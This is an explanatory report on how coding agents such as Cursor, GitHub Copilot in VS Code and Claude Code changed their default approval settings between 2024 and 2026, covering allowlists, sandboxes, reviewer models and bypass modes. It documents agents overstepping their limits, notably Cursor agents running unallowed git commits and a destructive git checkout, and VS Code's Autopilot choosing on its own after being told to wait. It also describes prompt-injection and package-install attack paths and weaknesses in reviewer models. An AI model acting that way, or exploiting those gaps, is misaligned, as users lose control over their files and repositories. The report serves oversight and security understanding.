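# How coding agents' default approval settings changed, 2024–2026

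## What an approval default is and how a release can change it

A coding agent is a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands over many steps to finish a software task. The user types a request, such as "add a login page", and the agent reads the project, changes the code, runs it and fixes what fails. Well-known examples are Cursor, a code editor; GitHub Copilot, which works inside Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code); Anthropic's Claude Code; OpenAI's Codex; and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. All of them can work on a developer's own computer and files, and each ships with a default for which actions need a person's approval. In late 2024 the usual default was to ask before running a command. Two years later, some of these products replace most of these requests with operating-system limits or checks by a second model, while others still ask the user.

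### Tool calls and approval prompts

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, for example to edit a file, run a command or fetch a web page. The surrounding program, which *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) calls the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. An approval prompt pauses this loop before the harness carries out a request. The harness shows the user the command, such as `rm -rf build`, which deletes a folder, and waits for the user to allow or refuse it.

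By November 2024, the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside programs, recommended in *Tools* (2024) that a person always be able to deny a tool call. It also recommended showing the user a call's inputs before the call runs, so that private data isn't sent out unnoticed. Neither was a requirement. The protocol's 2026 draft still recommends that a person be able to deny a call.

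Cursor's *Agent Security* gives two reasons for approval prompts. One is prompt injection, in which a web page, file or tool result contains instructions to the agent that the user did not give. The other is hallucination, in which the model makes something up. Either can cause serious harm through a terminal command, which runs with the user's own rights and can delete, send or publish things in ways the user can't undo. Edits to a project are easier to reverse, at least when the developer uses version control.

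Cursor's early releases treated edits and commands differently. On 17 December 2024, Cursor (2024) released a version whose agent saved its edits to disk automatically, with an optional "Yolo Mode" that also let it run terminal commands automatically. The option implies that commands needed approval by default. Claude Code's original default was stricter, requiring approval for edits as well as commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes that default as "purposefully conservative".

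### Five ways to remove a prompt

Suppose a developer asks for a page with charts. The agent picks a charting library and makes a tool call to run `npm install` followed by the library's name. npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, downloads the package from a public registry and adds it to the project.

When an approval prompt appears, the user decides whether to allow the install, mostly based on the package's name. The model may have invented that name, and Sharma and colleagues point out that an attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it. Agents also recall old versions from their training data. Without a checking tool, Claude Opus 5.5 declared an out-of-date version in 29% of 146 runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39% of 139. None of those cases came from npm, whose install command looks up the latest release automatically, so in this example the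 invented name is the bigger worry.

In July 2026, npm version 12 changed what an approved install can do. Until then, npm automatically ran any installation scripts that came with a package, so one click on "allow" could run a stranger's code. Now those scripts run only if the project explicitly allows them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains. The developer reviews the waiting scripts and saves the approvals in the project's `package.json` file, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). A malicious package can still work without an installation script if its code runs when the program or its tests first use the package. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes one such package, which had millions of logged downloads.

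**Accepting edits automatically** lets the agent change files in the workspace, the project folder it has open, without asking. In Claude Code, this mode also allows a few file commands inside that folder, such as `mv`, `cp` and `rm`, according to Anthropic. It doesn't allow `npm install`, so the user still decides whether to download the library. But the agent can add the library's name to `package.json`, which lists the project's dependencies, and the next person who runs a plain `npm install` there will download it.

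An **allowlist** is a list of commands or tools that run without a prompt because the user or an administrator approved them earlier, perhaps by clicking "always allow" on a different package. Its effect depends heavily on how broad each entry is. In VS Code, an approved prefix covers whatever arguments follow it, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, so an entry for `npm install` would accept any package name. Microsoft calls rule-based approval of terminal commands a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", because the software that matches commands against the rules can misread them.

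**A sandbox** involves no judgement of the command. The operating system limits which files and network addresses the command can reach, and inside those limits it runs freely. For the charting library the outcome depends on the list of addresses:

- Cursor's default list includes the npm registry, as Cursor's *Run Modes* shows, so a sandboxed install can go ahead without a question.
- In Codex, package managers run under the same limits as any other command, OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains. Under the default permissions Codex asks before it uses the internet.
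- Claude Code's sandbox, as Anthropic describes it, prompts when a command needs a new address. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may request to run it again outside, and that request goes through the normal permission process.

A list of allowed addresses can't separate a good package from a bad one on the same registry. The sandbox can limit the damage from a bad package, but not completely. Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can read most of the computer by default, and that allowing an address as broad as github.com can open a path for data to leave. This protection also ends once the developer runs the finished project in an ordinary terminal.

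**A reviewer model** is a second model that allows or blocks the tool call in the user's place. Companies call it a classifier, a reviewer agent or an LLM judge. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's reviewer automatically allows the installation of packages that the project's files already declare. It has to evaluate a library that the agent has only just selected. When Claude Code itself sends the request for review, it includes the user's messages and the agent's actions but leaves out the results of tool calls, so hostile text in a web page cannot reach the reviewer directly. Cursor's reviewer, by contrast, can open files on the user's machine, for example to read a script that a command is about to run.

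Both companies acknowledge that the reviewer can make mistakes. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) describes a case that looks especially hard to catch. A third-party package includes setup instructions for the agent to run a command to fetch model files before running the tests. The command downloads another package, which sends the user's data elsewhere. Each step resembles routine setup, and Willison was "not sure how any version of auto mode could protect" against it.

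**A bypass mode** runs tool calls with no prompt and no reviewer model. Developers often call it YOLO mode, and it is named Run Everything in Cursor and Allow all in VS Code. Nobody approves the charting library, and any code in the package runs with the user's own access to the machine. A sandbox can still limit the agent, because prompts and sandboxes are separate controls. In VS Code, an enabled sandbox keeps restricting terminal commands under Allow all, whereas Codex's full-access setting removes both the sandbox and the prompts.

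Products also chain these methods, so a mode's name doesn't reliably indicate which one checks a particular action. In Cursor's Auto-review mode, allowlisted calls run immediately, other commands run in the sandbox where they can, and the reviewer model handles the rest. The sandbox allows access to the npm registry by default, so a command can download a package without the reviewer examining it.

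### What "default" can mean in a release note

Companies use the word for at least five different changes.

The simplest way a release can change an approval default is to change the starting mode, the approval setting a new session has when the user hasn't chosen one. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start with a reviewer model in place of most approval prompts.

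A company can also keep the same starting mode but change which actions it allows without approval. New Copilot sessions in VS Code start with Manual permissions unless someone has configured otherwise, but common read-only commands still run without a prompt. If Microsoft adds a command to the built-in rules, users see fewer prompts even though the setting on their screen stays the same. These changes are easy to miss because the company doesn't announce a new mode.

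An availability default determines whether users can select a mode from the menu without first enabling it, not whether sessions start in that mode. Release notes often don't distinguish between the two, as in "Autopilot is enabled by default" from Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.124* (2026).

A release can also change which option is recommended. In the change table in *Run Modes*, Cursor records that Auto-review "shipped as the recommended default" on 29 May 2026. A recommendation influences people who open the settings, but it doesn't determine which mode applies to people who never open them. Cursor's wording doesn't make clear whether Auto-review applies to them too.

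Finally, a default may differ between new and existing users. A week before the Auto-review release, Cursor stopped offering new users the Ask Every Time option. They could get the same behaviour only by choosing Allowlist and leaving the list empty. In August, Anthropic moved existing users who had never set a default to auto mode. Those who had set another default kept it, though Anthropic would ask some of them once whether they wanted to switch.

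The default can also vary by plan and by organisation. Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers in August, and administrators can use a managed setting to fix the starting mode for everyone in their organisation.

The default also depends on the surface, which is where the agent runs (a terminal, an editor or a company's cloud). By late 2026, Claude Code started in auto mode in an interactive terminal, but in Manual mode when a script launched it with no mode set. Cursor's cloud agents never ask for approval, since each runs on a dedicated machine. VS Code always uses Allow all for sessions in a worktree, a separate working copy of the project. A claim about "the default" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the product, version, plan and surface.

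### Four actions for comparing products

The companies' mode names do not correspond to one another, so a comparison has to check the same set of actions for every agent. Four actions work well for this because each exposes the user to a different kind of harm.

- **Editing a project file.** The developer can usually reverse it. Cursor lets its agent edit most workspace files without approval, but warns that a project set to reload automatically may execute the change before anyone has read it.
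- **Running the tests.** This looks harmless and executes code, including the code of every package the tests load.
- **Installing a package from the network.** The action brings in code from outside, with the risks described above.
- **Pushing to a remote repository.** A push sends the work to a shared copy on a server, where colleagues and automatic deployment systems may pick it up. Claude Code's reviewer model permits ordinary pushes to the repository in use, even to its main branch, and blocks forced pushes by default, which can overwrite other people's work.

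### How to date a change

A dated release note is better evidence of a past default than a documentation page, because it ties a change to a version and a day. Documentation describes the current product, and companies often overwrite it without notice. In May 2026, Cursor's security page included advice to review every command; by September, Cursor had replaced that advice with a pointer to the run modes. According to the September version, terminal commands still needed approval by default, months after Cursor had introduced Auto-review as its recommended default. When live pages conflict like this, the dated entry is better evidence of what Cursor released, though its vague wording limits what it can show.

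Even dated announcements need checking, because they can be edited later or published before the change takes effect. Willison copied the title of Anthropic's August post the day after it appeared, when it named the Pro, Max and Team plans. The title now includes a fourth plan, Ultra. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) lists auto mode as becoming the default, but the switch took effect a week later.

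Forum reports rank last because each describes a single installation, and something other than the release may have caused what the user saw. They can still reveal a change that no company documented. Anthropic, for example, can turn auto mode off from its own servers, which makes sessions start in Manual mode, so a user who still gets prompts after a release hasn't shown that the release note was wrong.

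## Cursor: from asking before each command to automatic review

Cursor's owner, SpaceX, renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November 2026 and kept the agent harness (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). All the approval changes from 2024 to October 2026 came out under the Cursor name.

Cursor introduced its first agent in version 0.43, in November 2024. The agent could use the terminal and choose which files to read, according to Cursor's *Agent is ready and UI refresh*, a changelog page for the early versions. On 17 December, version 0.44 added the optional Yolo Mode for terminal commands. In February 2025, version 0.46 made the agent the default way to use Cursor's AI features, so many more people presumably saw approval prompts. That release also extended Yolo Mode to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a patch soon let users exclude those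 tools. Cursor gave no reason in these notes for adding or extending Yolo Mode.

By mid-2025 Cursor was calling the feature auto-run, and users could configure it with an allowlist and a denylist, which named commands that should never run without approval. The denylist covered only the commands a user had thought to add. In the forum thread *Cursor execute git alone and commit his changes*, a user with git on neither list found the agent making commits (saved entries in a project's history). The user wanted git on the denylist by default. A reply explained that this was "not a bug" because many people who use auto-run like frequent commits.

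Cursor 1.3 removed the denylist in July 2025. AlternativeTo's *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls* reported that auto-run now relied on allowlists, a change made for security. Under this stricter rule, which lasted about three months, the agent stopped at any command that wasn't on the allowlist.

### File edits: review comes afterwards

Since version 0.44, the agent has saved its edits to disk as it works. The user reviews them afterwards in a diff, which marks added lines green and removed lines red, and can keep or undo each change. Cursor also takes snapshots, called checkpoints, that can restore the project to an earlier state.

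In April 2026, Al-Hakimi reported in *Cursor keeps forcing auto-accept when in agent mode* that the agent still wrote to files after the user had selected "Ask Every Time". Cursor's staff replied that the setting covered only terminal commands and MCP tools, but Al-Hakimi pointed out that its description included "file writes". Staff agreed that it was valid to expect the setting to cover file writes and offered to get either the behaviour or the description changed.

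Meanwhile, Cursor made it easier to skip reviewing edits after the agent had made them. In version 2.5, released in February 2026, diffs appeared by default only in a separate review panel, and committing the project automatically accepted any edits still waiting for review. Cursor's *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents* also records the removal of the Dotfile Protection setting. Dotfiles are configuration files whose names begin with a dot, and some control what other programs run. Cursor said it removed the setting because it caused "unexpected approval prompts".

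In March a pop-up began offering users "auto keep", which applies edits without showing the diffs. One user reported in *Not able to find the toggle to turn off the auto keep* (2026) that they had accepted out of curiosity and then couldn't turn it off. The settings page called it Inline Diffs, and staff conceded that the naming was confusing. In May they gave the same explanation to a user who had lost the keep and undo buttons after updating, in *Cursor 3.5.17 removed Keep/Undo and applies Agent changes directly*. Of these changes, only the end of Dotfile Protection removed an approval prompt, because ordinary edits never had one. The others made it more likely that an edit would be committed before anyone had read it.

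### October 2025: an unlisted command runs

Cursor 1.7 introduced sandboxed terminals in beta in September 2025. Some users discovered the feature when the agent did something they had not allowed.

One user was running a build dated 14 October when the agent ran `git commit`, which wasn't on the user's allowlist. Cursor labelled the action in the chat "Auto-Run command in sandbox: git commit". In the resulting thread, *Dangerous change in last update!*, Cursor's staff said the sandbox was "bypassing your Command Allowlist" because the command ran in an isolated environment. They called this safer because the sandbox "doesn't affect your real file system".

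The user answered that the commit was real, as the sandbox's design would suggest. Git keeps a project's history in a hidden folder inside the project, and the sandbox limits that Cursor published about two weeks later allowed writing to the project. A sandbox of that kind protects the rest of the computer from the agent but does little to protect the project itself.

The user then tried other combinations of settings, but Cursor either asked about every command or let unlisted commands run. Another user suggested turning on "Legacy Terminal Tool", which made the sandbox settings disappear and brought back the allowlist. Staff recommended the same workaround for months afterwards.

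A longer complaint, *No allow list for commands in plan mode?*, shows why the sandbox was a poor substitute for some people. This user had built a list of harmless commands, such as `pwd` and `git log`, and had deliberately left out `rm`, `git reset` and `ssh`. The resulting prompts prevented damage and also stopped the agent at points where the user could judge its approach. A sandbox prevents only some of that damage and doesn't stop the agent for review. The user rolled back through several versions to recover the old behaviour. Staff said that some users had problems with the allowlist, so "the safe approach was to use a sandbox instead".

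### Version 2.0 makes the sandbox the default on macOS

Cursor released version 2.0 at the end of October 2025. The changelog entry, *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*, announced that agents' shell commands on macOS would now run automatically in the sandbox by default unless they were on the allowlist. The entry gave no reason for the change.

Cursor's forum announcement, *Agent Sandboxing*, explained that users had been approving allowlist entries that were far too broad. Allowing `zsh`, for instance, lets the agent run any command, and even `find`, which searches for files, can delete them or start other programs. Cursor chose to build a sandbox instead of "extremely granular allowlist functionality", and expected the sandbox to maintain the existing level of security with fewer interruptions.

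Inside the sandbox, a command could:

- read and write in the open workspace and in `/tmp`, a folder for temporary files
- read the rest of the disk, except files the user had hidden from Cursor

It could not write anywhere else or use the network. The agent could ask to run a command outside these limits, but the user had to approve it. Cursor fell back on the allowlist for models that didn't yet support the sandbox.

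The announcement described a narrower change than the changelog entry did. The change applied when the "Run in Sandbox" setting was active, and only on the Pro, Pro Plus and Ultra plans. Team and Enterprise customers had not yet received it. Cursor didn't say whether it also switched people who had never turned on auto-run. Users could choose Ask Every Time instead.

The allowlist used to determine which commands ran without approval. After the change, most commands ran without approval anyway, and the list determined which could run outside the sandbox, as Cursor's staff later explained in a reply to Nolte in *Ask Mode ignores Auto-Run Allowlist approval for shell commands*. This weakens Cursor's stated reason for the change. Users became less likely to add broad entries, but existing ones remained, so if a user had already allowed `zsh`, matching commands could run outside the sandbox.

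One user wrote in *2.0 - A step in the wrong direction* that ordinary commands, such as a script that checks code for errors, failed in the sandbox. That user had switched to running everything automatically and felt less secure than before. This is a single report, but people may turn off any sandbox that blocks routine work.

### How the git exception disappeared

Git commands were the main source of disputes, because they can destroy work without touching anything outside the workspace. Version 2.0 had an option to "allow git writes without approval", which implies that git writes were supposed to need approval unless the user turned that option on.

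Cursor didn't always ask users before running a command. In November 2025, a user of version 2.0.73 reported that the agent had tried to undo a change with `git checkout`, which replaced the file with its last committed version and erased all later edits. Staff replied in that thread, *2.0.73: executing unauthorized commands!*, that the report "confirms the bug". They had already called the same problem a "known issue" in October, in *Agents git committing when they shouldn't*.

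According to Cursor's list of changes, version 2.4 began allowing Git writes in sandboxes and let the agent edit its own rules and skills files there without approval. TestingCatalog's *Cursor 2.4 adds autonomous subagents and image generation* dates the release to 22 January 2026. Rules and skills files contain standing instructions, so an unwanted edit can affect later sessions. Cursor gave no reason for either change.

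By February, staff were describing the behaviour as intended, though they still called it a known issue. "Sandbox is meant to replace the allowlist", they wrote in *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, and they accepted that the settings page was misleading because it still displayed the allowlist as if it applied. That month another user found that a separate setting for confirming `git commit`, `git reset` and similar commands had disappeared after the update to 2.5, and asked why in *Agent executes destructive git commands without confirmation*. Cursor's notes for 2.5 name several removed settings, but not this one.

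### The 40% figure

On 18 February 2026 Cursor published its fullest case for the sandbox, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland. They argued that approving every command reduces risk only for a while, because as prompts accumulate, people stop reading them, especially when switching between several agents. They called this approval fatigue.

Cursor's main result is that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The company did not explain how it counted stops or whether the two groups were doing similar work, so some of the difference may come from who used the sandbox and for what. The figure measures interruptions, so it does not show whether the sandbox prevented more harm than the prompts had.

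Betts and colleagues reported that about a third of requests on supported platforms ran with the sandbox, a modest share given that it had been the macOS default since October. By then Cursor had extended it to Linux and to Windows, where it runs inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows. In March, Windows users without WSL2 still fell back to Ask Every Time, according to staff in *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most*, so two people on the same version of Cursor could have different defaults.

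The sandbox protects a few sensitive files inside the workspace, including those in the git hooks folder. Git hooks are scripts that git runs automatically at certain moments, such as before a commit. If an agent could write a hook, the script would later run in the user's own terminal, outside the sandbox.

Betts and colleagues also had to teach the agent when to ask. In early tests, it kept retrying blocked commands unchanged. They revised the error message to identify the limit responsible and sometimes recommend requesting more access.

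Most of the remaining approval requests were for internet access, and version 2.5, released the same week, removed many of them. Sandboxed commands, which had no network access when the sandbox launched in October, could now reach a built-in list of addresses. Cursor said that `npm install`, `pip install` and `git clone` worked "out of the box".

### May 2026: Ask Every Time closes, Auto-review opens

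In March 2026, Cursor's staff still listed three modes: Ask Every Time, Run Everything, and Run in Sandbox, which they recommended. Cursor's change table shows how this list changed in May.

Version 3.5, dated 22 May, deprecated Ask Every Time and closed it to new users. It also merged Run in Sandbox into the Allowlist mode as an option. The table lists no reason for either change. Cursor's documentation recommends Allowlist with an empty list as the replacement for Ask Every Time, but this works only if sandboxing is off. With sandboxing on, a supported command runs in the sandbox whether or not it is on the list. Nolte had set up an empty allowlist and found that shell commands ran without approval when the agent was in Ask mode, which is meant for questions about the code. Despite the documentation's recommendation, a staff member asked why anyone would choose an empty allowlist over Ask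 Every Time.

A week later, on 29 May, version 3.6 introduced Auto-review as the "recommended default". In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak clarified that it was the default for new users, while existing users had to turn it on themselves. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) recorded that by 23 June Cursor had revised several documentation pages to present Auto-review as the default mode.

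Auto-review applies to shell commands, MCP tools and requests to fetch web pages. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes three checks, in this order:

1. **Allowlist.** If the call matches an entry, it runs immediately, with no review.
2. **Sandbox.** A shell command that can work within the sandbox's limits runs there, also with no review. On systems without a supported sandbox, Cursor skips this step.
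3. **Reviewer model.** Everything else goes to a second model, along with the user's current request and any custom instructions. It can allow the call, send the agent to look for another approach, or have Cursor show an approval prompt.

In Auto-review, if a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent can retry it outside, and a reviewer model examines the retry and can approve it. In version 2.0, the user had to approve running a command outside the sandbox.

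When the reviewer blocks an action, it sends its explanation back to the agent, which can choose a safer route. If the agent decides that the action makes sense despite the objection, Cursor shows the user an approval prompt. This avoids many unnecessary prompts, but it also lets the model under review influence whether the user learns of the disagreement.

Users can give the reviewer instructions in plain English. For example, "Every AWS CLI command should go through approval first" makes it more likely to block commands that control Amazon's cloud services. The instruction doesn't guarantee a block, because a model makes the decision, and it has no effect on commands that the allowlist or sandbox has already let through.

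The reviewer runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the fallback. Both are small, fast models. If a company's administrator blocks Claude Haiku 4.5 for unrelated reasons, Auto-review can become unavailable, and employees then use Allowlist instead.

### What the reviewer blocks, and what Cursor measured

Like the sandbox team, Gomes and McPeak started from the problem that people who see too many prompts stop reading them. They wanted the agent to work freely when little was at stake and slow down when its next action could do serious harm. The reviewer should therefore check whether the user's request justifies an action, not just whether the action looks risky.

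They reported three figures:

- The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines.
- About 7% of chats in Auto-review have at least one interruption.
- Some enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked.

These figures count different things, so they don't show a fall from 40% to 4%. The 40% comes from some organisations under earlier arrangements. The 4% excludes everything that the allowlist or sandbox handled first, and Gomes and McPeak wrote that only a small share of actions reach the reviewer. The 7% counts whole chats, each of which may contain dozens of actions, but it supports the claim that users rarely see a prompt.

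None of the three shows how often the reviewer is right. To test the reviewer, Cursor took about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions, removed duplicates and labelled the remaining 6,122 examples. Because dangerous actions were rare in those examples, the team also invented cases in which the agent read secrets, touched live customer data or followed instructions from an untrusted source. They also ran cases repeatedly to find any that the reviewer sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked. Gomes and McPeak published no results from these tests, so outsiders can't tell what share of dangerous actions the reviewer lets through.

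Cursor acknowledged that Auto-review makes mistakes "in both directions" and told users to treat it as a convenience, not a security boundary. Microsoft gives similar advice about VS Code's command rules. For strict control, Cursor recommended Allowlist and approving calls by hand.

The table shows how these releases changed the handling of the four test actions, assuming an empty allowlist and otherwise standard settings.

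| Version and mode | Edit a project file | Run the tests | Install a package | Push to a remote repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44, December 2024, Yolo Mode off | No prompt | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| 2.0, October 2025, Run in Sandbox (macOS) | No prompt | Runs in sandbox | Asks, because it needs the network | Asks, because it needs the network |
| 2.5, February 2026, Run in Sandbox | No prompt | Runs in sandbox | Runs in sandbox if the registry is an allowed address | Can run in sandbox if the server is an allowed address; otherwise asks |
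| 3.6, May 2026, Auto-review | No prompt | Runs in sandbox | Runs in sandbox if the registry is an allowed address | Can run in sandbox if the server is an allowed address; otherwise goes to the reviewer |

Cursor's current list of default addresses includes github.com, gitlab.com and bitbucket.org, three well-known code hosts. A push to one of them can therefore qualify for the sandbox and skip the reviewer, even though it changes code on a server where colleagues may already be using the result.

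### Changes that added a check

Cursor also tightened some controls. Version 2.5 made Ask mode read-only even for users who had selected Run Everything. It also let Enterprise administrators set an organisation-wide policy for which addresses sandboxed commands could reach.

The most substantial later addition was a setting called Workspace, introduced in version 3.23 on 1 October 2026. Until then, the agent could read any file the user's account could, including private keys and documents from other projects, unless the user had hidden it. With Workspace on, the agent asks before reading anything outside the project folder, except in locations the user has approved. On macOS and Linux, the setting also narrows what sandboxed commands can read. Enterprise administrators can require it for everyone. Cursor gave no reason for the setting in its change table, but a clear benefit is that commands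 can't send secrets to an allowed address if they can't read them.

This was a new option, though, and by default the agent can still read outside the workspace without asking. The option also has no effect in Run Everything.

Cursor documents three further protections, for browser tools, deleting files, and changing files outside the workspace. These can require approval even when a mode would otherwise let the call run. The file-deletion protection is relevant to the user who never wanted `rm` to run without approval, but it wouldn't stop a `git checkout` that overwrites a file without deleting it.

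These settings apply only to agents on the user's own computer, because Cursor's cloud agents never ask for approval. Since version 2.5, a user can plan a task locally and then choose "Build in Cloud". A cloud agent then carries out the task without approval prompts, whichever mode the user has selected on the desktop.

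## GitHub Copilot in VS Code: more commands run unasked, manual approval stays the default

Microsoft released Copilot's "agent mode" on 24 February 2025 in VS Code Insiders, the editor's preview build, about three months after Cursor released its agent. Like Cursor's agent at launch, it could edit files freely but had to ask before running a command. Nikolic (2025), in *Introducing GitHub Copilot agent mode (preview)*, explained that the agent sometimes went off track, so the terminal tool required approval and users could undo the last edit. The team already planned to let users approve specific terminal commands in advance.

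Microsoft owns GitHub, and both publish notes on VS Code releases. The following month, GitHub wrote that agent mode ran terminal commands "(with your permission)". Users could edit a command in the chat before running it. The agent could now also run a project's build tasks, which are commands the project defines, "automatically or when instructed to do so". Users could turn this feature off, but GitHub didn't make clear whether "automatically" meant without asking for approval.

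On 3 April 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that agent mode was available in VS Code Stable, the regular version of the editor, and would reach more users over the following weeks. According to Microsoft's *March 2025 (version 1.99)* (2025), users had to approve both tools and terminal commands. VS Code could remember a tool's approval for a session, for a workspace or everywhere, but it couldn't yet do this for terminal commands. From version 1.99, an experimental setting, `chat.tools.autoApprove`, removed the prompts for all tools, but only for users who turned it on.

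### Edits come first and review comes afterwards

VS Code applied Copilot's edits before the user had decided on them even before agent mode existed. In October 2024, GitHub (2024) introduced multi-file editing, which put Copilot's changes straight into the editor for the user to review. In March 2025, the review buttons became "Keep" and "Undo". Ordinary edits in agent mode never needed an approval prompt, because the user decided afterward whether to keep them.

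In version 1.99, VS Code saved edits to disk when the user chose to keep them. Now edits can already be on disk when the user reviews them, according to Microsoft's current guidance, *Secure development with AI in VS Code*.

Two releases in mid-2025 changed how users review the agent's changes. Version 1.103 added checkpoints, on by default, which let users restore the files and the conversation to an earlier point. In version 1.104, staging a file (marking it for the next commit) or committing it in the Source Control view began to count as accepting the agent's changes to it. Cursor adopted the same rule for commits five months later.

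Version 1.104, released on 11 September 2025, also tightened the default. As Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) explains, an agent that can edit any file in the workspace might damage a configuration file, by accident or because someone had manipulated it, with immediate effects on the machine. From then on the agent had to ask before editing:

- common system folders
- dotfiles
- anything outside the workspace

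Users could change the list through a setting. Cursor went the other way in February 2026, when it removed its Dotfile Protection.

Microsoft now describes the rule's gaps. The rule covers only edits made with supported editing tools, so a terminal command could still change the same file, and the modes that approve everything can skip the check.

Users who want a prompt before every edit can get closer to that by switching from Copilot's own agent to Anthropic's Claude, which VS Code also runs as an alternative harness. Its Request approval mode there prompts them before applying changes.

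### Terminal commands: an empty list, then built-in rules

Microsoft released the promised terminal approvals as an experiment on 9 July 2025, in *June 2025 (version 1.102)* (2025). Users could add commands to an allowlist by their opening words or by a regular expression, a pattern for matching text.

Because commands can be chained or nested, VS Code also checked their parts against the allowlist. `foo && bar` runs two commands in a row, and VS Code skipped the prompt only if the allowlist covered both. `echo $(pwd)` runs `pwd` and prints the result, so VS Code checked both the whole command and `pwd` alone. A separate deny list took priority over the allowlist, so a user could approve everything starting with `npm run` but add `npm run danger` to the deny list and still get a prompt for it.

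This release didn't change the default, because Microsoft shipped the allowlist empty while it considered what to include. The candidates were commands that mostly read or print, such as `ls`, `cat` and `pwd`. The proposed deny list included `rm` (deletes files), `curl` (transfers data over the network) and `chmod` (changes file permissions).

Microsoft approved a few commands in advance partly because it counted VS Code's Workspace Trust as protection against prompt injection. Workspace Trust has the user confirm that they trust a project folder before its contents can run, but it doesn't protect against hostile text on a web page that the agent reads later. In September Microsoft added a warning for commands that fetch web content, such as `curl` and `wget`, because they were "a common vector for prompt injection attacks".

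In August, Microsoft's *July 2025 (version 1.103)* (2025) merged the two lists into one setting, `chat.tools.terminal.autoApprove`, in which each rule either approves a command or requires a prompt. Rules could now also match against the complete command line, so a user could require approval for any line that mentioned a PowerShell script anywhere in it.

Version 1.104 expanded the built-in rules and added a switch for the whole feature that organisations could control. The built-in rules took effect only after each user opted in through a dropdown in the chat. In September 2025, a user who hadn't opted in still approved terminal commands one by one.

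The same release made it easier to write narrow rules. When a command needed approval, VS Code could offer to add a rule for it, suggesting `npm test` instead of the much broader `npm` where that made more sense. After an automatic approval, the chat showed which rule had applied. Microsoft responded to the problem of overly broad rules by helping users write better ones, while the same problem led Cursor to build its sandbox the following month.

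Microsoft was stricter about `chat.tools.autoApprove`, the setting that approved everything. It had seen people turn the setting on "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences", and some wrongly believed that terminal approvals depended on it. Version 1.104 renamed the setting and deliberately didn't carry over users' old choices, one of the few changes in these products to withdraw a permission that users had already given. Everyone who had used the setting got prompts again until they turned it back on, and a "deservedly scary-looking warning" then appeared on first use.

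### March 2026: quicker ways to stop the prompts

Six months later, Microsoft made the same bypass much easier to turn on. Version 1.110 let users switch global auto-approval on or off by typing `/autoApprove` or `/yolo` in the chat (GitHub, 2026). GitHub suggested pairing the command with terminal sandboxing to keep the agent within boundaries.

Microsoft later narrowed the `/yolo` command. According to the November 2026 documentation, it bypasses approvals only for the current session, and users must change the global setting to bypass them in every workspace.

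Version 1.111 followed on 9 March with a permissions picker below the chat box. It offered three levels:

- **Default Approvals** followed the user's existing approval settings and asked about anything they didn't cover.
- **Bypass Approvals** ran every tool call without a prompt.
- **Autopilot** did the same, and also answered the agent's own questions and kept it working until it judged the task complete.

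David Ramel tried all three for Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot (Preview) for AI Prompts* (2026). He asked the agent to fetch a blog post, write a 700-word article, find an official code repository and check the word count with PowerShell. Under Default Approvals, it stopped for permission nine times in one test and 13 times in another, including each time it tried to check the word count. A couple of runs on a writing task can't give a typical count for programming, but they show how many prompts a small job could produce when it depended on commands that no rule covered.

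Bypass Approvals and Autopilot both eliminated those stops, so Ramel set up a case to tell them apart. He told the agent to stop and ask which repository to link if it found more than one. With Bypass Approvals, the agent asked and waited, but with Autopilot it asked, got no immediate answer and chose a repository itself. Autopilot's instruction to keep working had overridden his instruction to stop. Autopilot therefore removes the agent's ability to wait for a person when the task is ambiguous, a safeguard unrelated to dangerous commands.

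Autopilot was a preview feature. Ramel had to enable it with the `chat.autopilot.enabled` setting, and VS Code then displayed a confirmation prompt the first time he selected it.

### "Autopilot is now enabled by default"

Manual approval stayed the default when Microsoft released VS Code 1.124 on 10 June 2026, though readers of the release notes could easily conclude otherwise. Microsoft wrote that "Autopilot is now enabled by default in VS Code" a few lines after describing Autopilot as a level at which agents act without the user's explicit approval for each action.

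Techzine's *VS Code 1.124 Autopilot enabled by default, smarter agents* reported that the release "enables Autopilot by default for all users" and described agents that run tools and modify files without approval at every step. Both statements closely follow Microsoft's wording. Techzine also mentioned that users can set their own default through `chat.permissions.default`, but it didn't explain that this separate setting determines how a new chat starts.

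The March releases help explain the release note. Until June, users had to turn on `chat.autopilot.enabled` before using Autopilot. Turning it on for everyone makes Autopilot available in the menu but does not select it. Microsoft goes on to say that organisations could control Autopilot's "visibility and usage" and that users could separately configure the permission level for new chats, which fits this reading.

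GitHub's (2026) summary of versions 1.123 to 1.127, published on 8 July, also suggests that manual approval stayed the default. GitHub wrote that Autopilot had become better at judging when a task is finished and needed less steering. It didn't mention a switch to starting every session without approvals, which would have been the largest change in those releases. GitHub also described the agent's browser tools as "enabled by default", meaning that agents had them available.

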